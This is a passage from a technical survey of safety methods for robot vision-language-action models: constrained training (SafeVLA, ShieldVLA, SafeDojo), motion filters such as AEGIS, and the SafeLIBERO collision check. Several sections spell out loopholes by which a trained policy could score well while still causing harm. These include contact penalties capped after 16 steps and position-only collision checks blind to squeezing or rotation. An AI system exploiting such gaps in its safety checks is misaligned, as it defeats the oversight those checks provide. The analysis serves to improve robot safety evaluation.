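Here m is the smallest distance so far, and α now sets how quickly the factor rises with distance. If α were 20 per metre, a hand would keep 86% of its reward if its closest approach so far were 10 cm, 63% if it were 5 cm, and 33% if it were 2 cm. Backing away would not restore the reward, because m never increases.

A factor based on the smallest distance so far in the episode discourages brief, risky passes, which a factor based on the current distance penalizes only while the hand is close. But once the hand has come within 2 cm of one box, it can pass 2 cm from every other object without reducing the reward further. A close approach also lowers the reward for every remaining step, so an early one is penalized more than a late one.

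When other objects bury the target, the hand has to touch some of them, so the factor is low whatever the robot does and can't distinguish a gentle nudge from a shove. The fingertip force limit in the last stage of training partly makes up for this.

The distance is approximate. The program measures from 11 points on the fingers to 50 points sampled from all the non-target objects, which is three or four points per object in a scene with 15 objects. The forearm could hit a box while every measured distance stays large. Also, if the target ends up far from its goal, the sum in the first bracket could be negative, and moving closer to other objects would then reduce the loss.

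The policy's listed observations include the current distances but not the smallest distance so far, so two moments can look identical to the policy and earn different rewards. Adding the smallest distance to the observations would remove this ambiguity. The experiments did not compare using the closest approach with using the current distance, so they do not show how much the memory contributed to the gentler grasps.

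### Constrained training with SafeVLA and ShieldVLA

Researchers have applied constrained reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models. These models have usually learned from demonstrations first, so, like the agents in two-stage training, they can already do part of the task when the constraint takes effect.

SafeVLA (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is based on PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained method that Ni and colleagues also tried. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) describes SafeVLA's benchmark, in which a simulated mobile robot with an arm works in homes with five kinds of hazard: corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, critical points and dangerous equipment.

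Tayal and Nambi compared SafeVLA with the same model fine-tuned without a safety constraint. In fetching, SafeVLA succeeded without a violation in 34% of episodes, compared with 15% for the unconstrained model, and its mean cost per episode was 8.98, compared with 14.1. In navigation, SafeVLA succeeded without a violation in 59% of episodes, compared with 45%, and its mean cost was 1.82, compared with 13.2.

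Costs in this method are never negative, so a robot can't cancel a cost by putting an object back. However, the budget limits only the average cost, so harmless episodes can still offset rare accidents, as described earlier. A hazard outside the five categories may also add no cost.

ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's own method, computes its cost from camera images. A separate vision-language model scores each frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is touching it. The navigation tasks use five questions with different weights. A simple statistical model then converts the total into a safety margin, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. The only human-style label the method requires is one per episode, marking whether anything unsafe happened.

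A second network learns to predict the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from then on. Training improves only the task reward when the predicted margin is good, and only safety when it is bad. Like a peak penalty, this method depends on the worst moment, but it uses the worst moment still to come instead of the worst so far. A gentle knock at step 50 therefore still counts after a harder one at step 10, because the network makes a new prediction at every step.

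In a task where a simulated arm had to reach past a cylinder, safe success was 10% without a safety method, 34% with SafeVLA and 45% with ShieldVLA. The mean costs were 45.0, 13.4 and 3.5. Tayal and Nambi also tested the switch between the two goals on its own, using a wheeled robot. Safe success was 54% with the switch and 33% when the same safety predictions were used as an ordinary penalty. The costs were similar, at 6.9 and 7.8, so the switch mainly helped the robot do more of its task in that test.

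The cost signal is weakest shortly before contact, when it matters most. On those frames, the best version of the image scorer achieved 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of safe from unsafe frames. An image also shows little about force, so a finger resting on a glass and one about to crack it may get the same score. With a simpler signal that recorded only whether a collision had occurred, the arm's cost was 1.2 instead of 3.5, but safe success fell from 45% to 25%.

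### Training on imagined collisions

*SafeDojo* (2026) runs reinforcement learning inside a video model, so the robot doesn't hit anything during this training. The model predicts what the cameras would see after each movement the policy proposes. One network estimates whether the task has succeeded, and another predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The contact network learned from simulated attempts, half of which contained collisions.

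An imagined attempt's score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. Averaging over the whole attempt would let a long stretch of safe motion dilute a short collision. Restoring the scene afterward doesn't lower the score, because the earlier contact still counts.

The formula still penalizes some contact lightly or not at all. Suppose the predictions are perfect, with 1 for contact and 0 otherwise. A violent blow lasting one step incurs a penalty of 0.06, and three steps of contact incur 0.19, which is within the budget. After 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds at 20 steps per second, further contact adds no penalty. The formula therefore penalizes a short, hard hit less than a long, gentle touch. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that its yes-or-no contact labels leave out force and distance, but does not report a policy that learned to hit harder.

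The main tests used *SafeLIBERO*, a benchmark of 16 tabletop tasks with an added obstacle. At Level I the obstacle stands near the target object, and at Level II it blocks the arm's path. The table gives Level I results for three policies that started from the same model. The collision column is an average over the 16 tasks.

| Training | Task success | Episodes without a collision | Safe success |
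|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free demonstrations only | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% |

SafeDojo avoided collisions only slightly more often than SafeVLA, and its lead in safe success came mainly from finishing more tasks. Specialization may explain part of the lead, because SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, whereas the paper refers to a single SafeVLA policy for a group of four tasks. At Level II, which neither had trained on, their safe success rates were almost equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

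In ten trials of each of five tasks on a real arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts, and 70% without touching the obstacle. A policy trained in a similar video model without a safety constraint completed 66%, but only 22% safely. The differences are large, though each task had few trials.

The initial weight on safety also mattered. In one simulated task, raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced both task success, from 74% to 36%, and safe success, from 58% to 26%.

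### How a motion filter works

A motion filter leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands just before the robot carries them out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced a filter called AEGIS for vision-language-action models. It works in four steps:

1. At the start of the episode, a vision-language model looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way.
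2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras measure its position and shape.
3. The program encloses the obstacle in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and the gripper in another.
4. At every step, it looks for the command closest to the policy's own that does not bring the two ellipsoids together too fast.

The last step uses a control barrier function, a rule that ties the permitted speed to the remaining gap. If h is the gap, the rule is:

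rate of change of h ≥ −10h

When the gripper is 5 cm from an obstacle, it may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 1 cm the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at zero the gripper may not move any closer. A gripper approaching at 0.2 m/s would therefore begin to slow down 2 cm from the obstacle. Hu and colleagues proved that this limit prevents collisions between the gripper and the obstacle, provided that the cameras identify and measure the obstacle correctly.

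They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO with π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model. In one setting the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, and in the other it could do both.

| Movements allowed | Policy | Episodes without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Translation only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | π0.5 | 17.1% | 57.8% |
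| Translation and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Task success rose because obstacles that the unfiltered robot knocked over often hid or blocked the target. This gain depends on the task. In Hao's simulation, where the gripper could pass through the pillars, task success stayed near 100% even when a policy collided in 80% of episodes, so avoiding collisions could hardly have raised it.

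### What SafeLIBERO counts as a collision

At every step, the benchmark's collision check adds up how far the obstacle has moved from its starting position along each of the three axes. If the sum exceeds 1 mm, the check latches and records a collision for the rest of the episode.

Putting the obstacle back would therefore not pass. Pushing it slowly would not pass either, because the code compares its position with the starting position, not with the position at the previous step. A push of 0.9 mm along one axis would pass, but a diagonal push across the table fails at about 0.7 mm. This limit is more than ten times as strict as the tolerance of about a centimetre that Ni and colleagues used, but it applies to only one object, so the robot can knock over anything else on the table without the code recording a collision.

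The check measures only position. A robot could turn the obstacle on the spot, squeeze it, or press down hard on a heavy pot without triggering it, as long as the object's recorded position barely changed. These gaps follow from the code, and Hu and colleagues did not train a policy against the check.

The 1 mm limit could also exaggerate harm by counting harmless touches. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) checked this by replaying the recorded movements. In collisions by the unfiltered policy, the obstacle moved a median of 148 mm, and it moved more than 10 mm in over 90% of them. With a filter that covered more of the arm, the median was 32.5 mm. So the benchmark mostly detects substantial pushes, and the filter made the remaining ones milder.

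Agarwal and Raghunathan also counted direct contact between robot and obstacle in a version of the benchmark with six kinds of obstacle motion, including no motion. By that count, collisions fell from 53.9% of episodes without a filter to 23.6% with AEGIS and 13.2% with their own filter. Under the 1 mm displacement rule, the rates were 65.6%, 35.7% and 27.3%, so the improvement does not depend on that rule. But with their filter, the simulator recorded no contact between the robot and the obstacle in more than half of the collisions counted under the displacement rule. In some of these, the robot may have pushed another object into the obstacle.

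### Safe failures and unguarded parts

Hu and colleagues reported collisions and task success separately, so with translation only, the rate of safe success (success without a collision) could be anywhere from 46.0% to 68.1%. When Agarwal and Raghunathan reran AEGIS on the original benchmark, it avoided collisions in 69.3% of episodes and succeeded in 64.9%, close to the original results with rotation. Safe success rose from 15.1% to 49.8%.

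The filter that also guarded the wrist and forearm raised the share of episodes without a collision by 58 percentage points. Safe successes accounted for 38 of these points. The other 20 came from episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but did not finish the task. These rose from 1.5% to 21.9% of all episodes. Hu and colleagues explain that a filter can push the gripper into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, from which the policy may not recover.

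The filter can hurt task performance more with a different policy. When *SafeDojo* tested AEGIS on its own starting model, collision avoidance rose from 63.9% to 81.5%, but task success fell from 52.1% to 32.4% and safe success from 39.0% to 28.5%. That model had already learned from collision-free demonstrations, so the filter had fewer collisions to prevent. This may be why the disruption outweighed the benefit.

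AEGIS guards only the gripper, and only against one obstacle, so the forearm can still sweep a bottle off the table. The gripper's ellipsoid has a fixed size, so a long object in its grasp may stick out of the protected region. The filter also does not limit how hard the fingers squeeze.

The policy trained without the filter, so it could not learn to exploit these gaps as it could those in a penalty. Fine-tuning the policy with the filter on and rewarding only task success could favour pushing the obstacle with the forearm, because nothing would penalise it.

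Later filters guard more of the arm. Agarwal and Raghunathan place five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, which reduced collisions to 25.2%, from 31.3% with only the gripper guarded. Task success fell from 65.6% to 61.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, and if no command satisfies its rule, the program carries out the policy's original command.

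Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, treat every object except the current target as an obstacle and stop the robot if no safe command exists. They identify the target from the policy's own attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image influence its next movement, and track objects as they move. With moving obstacles, their filter's collision rate averaged 27% across four groups of tasks, compared with 71% for a filter that measured the scene only once. But in the group with the longest tasks, success with moving obstacles fell from 63.5% without a filter to 45.5% with theirs.

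Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried the wider filter on a real arm while a person moved a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without it.
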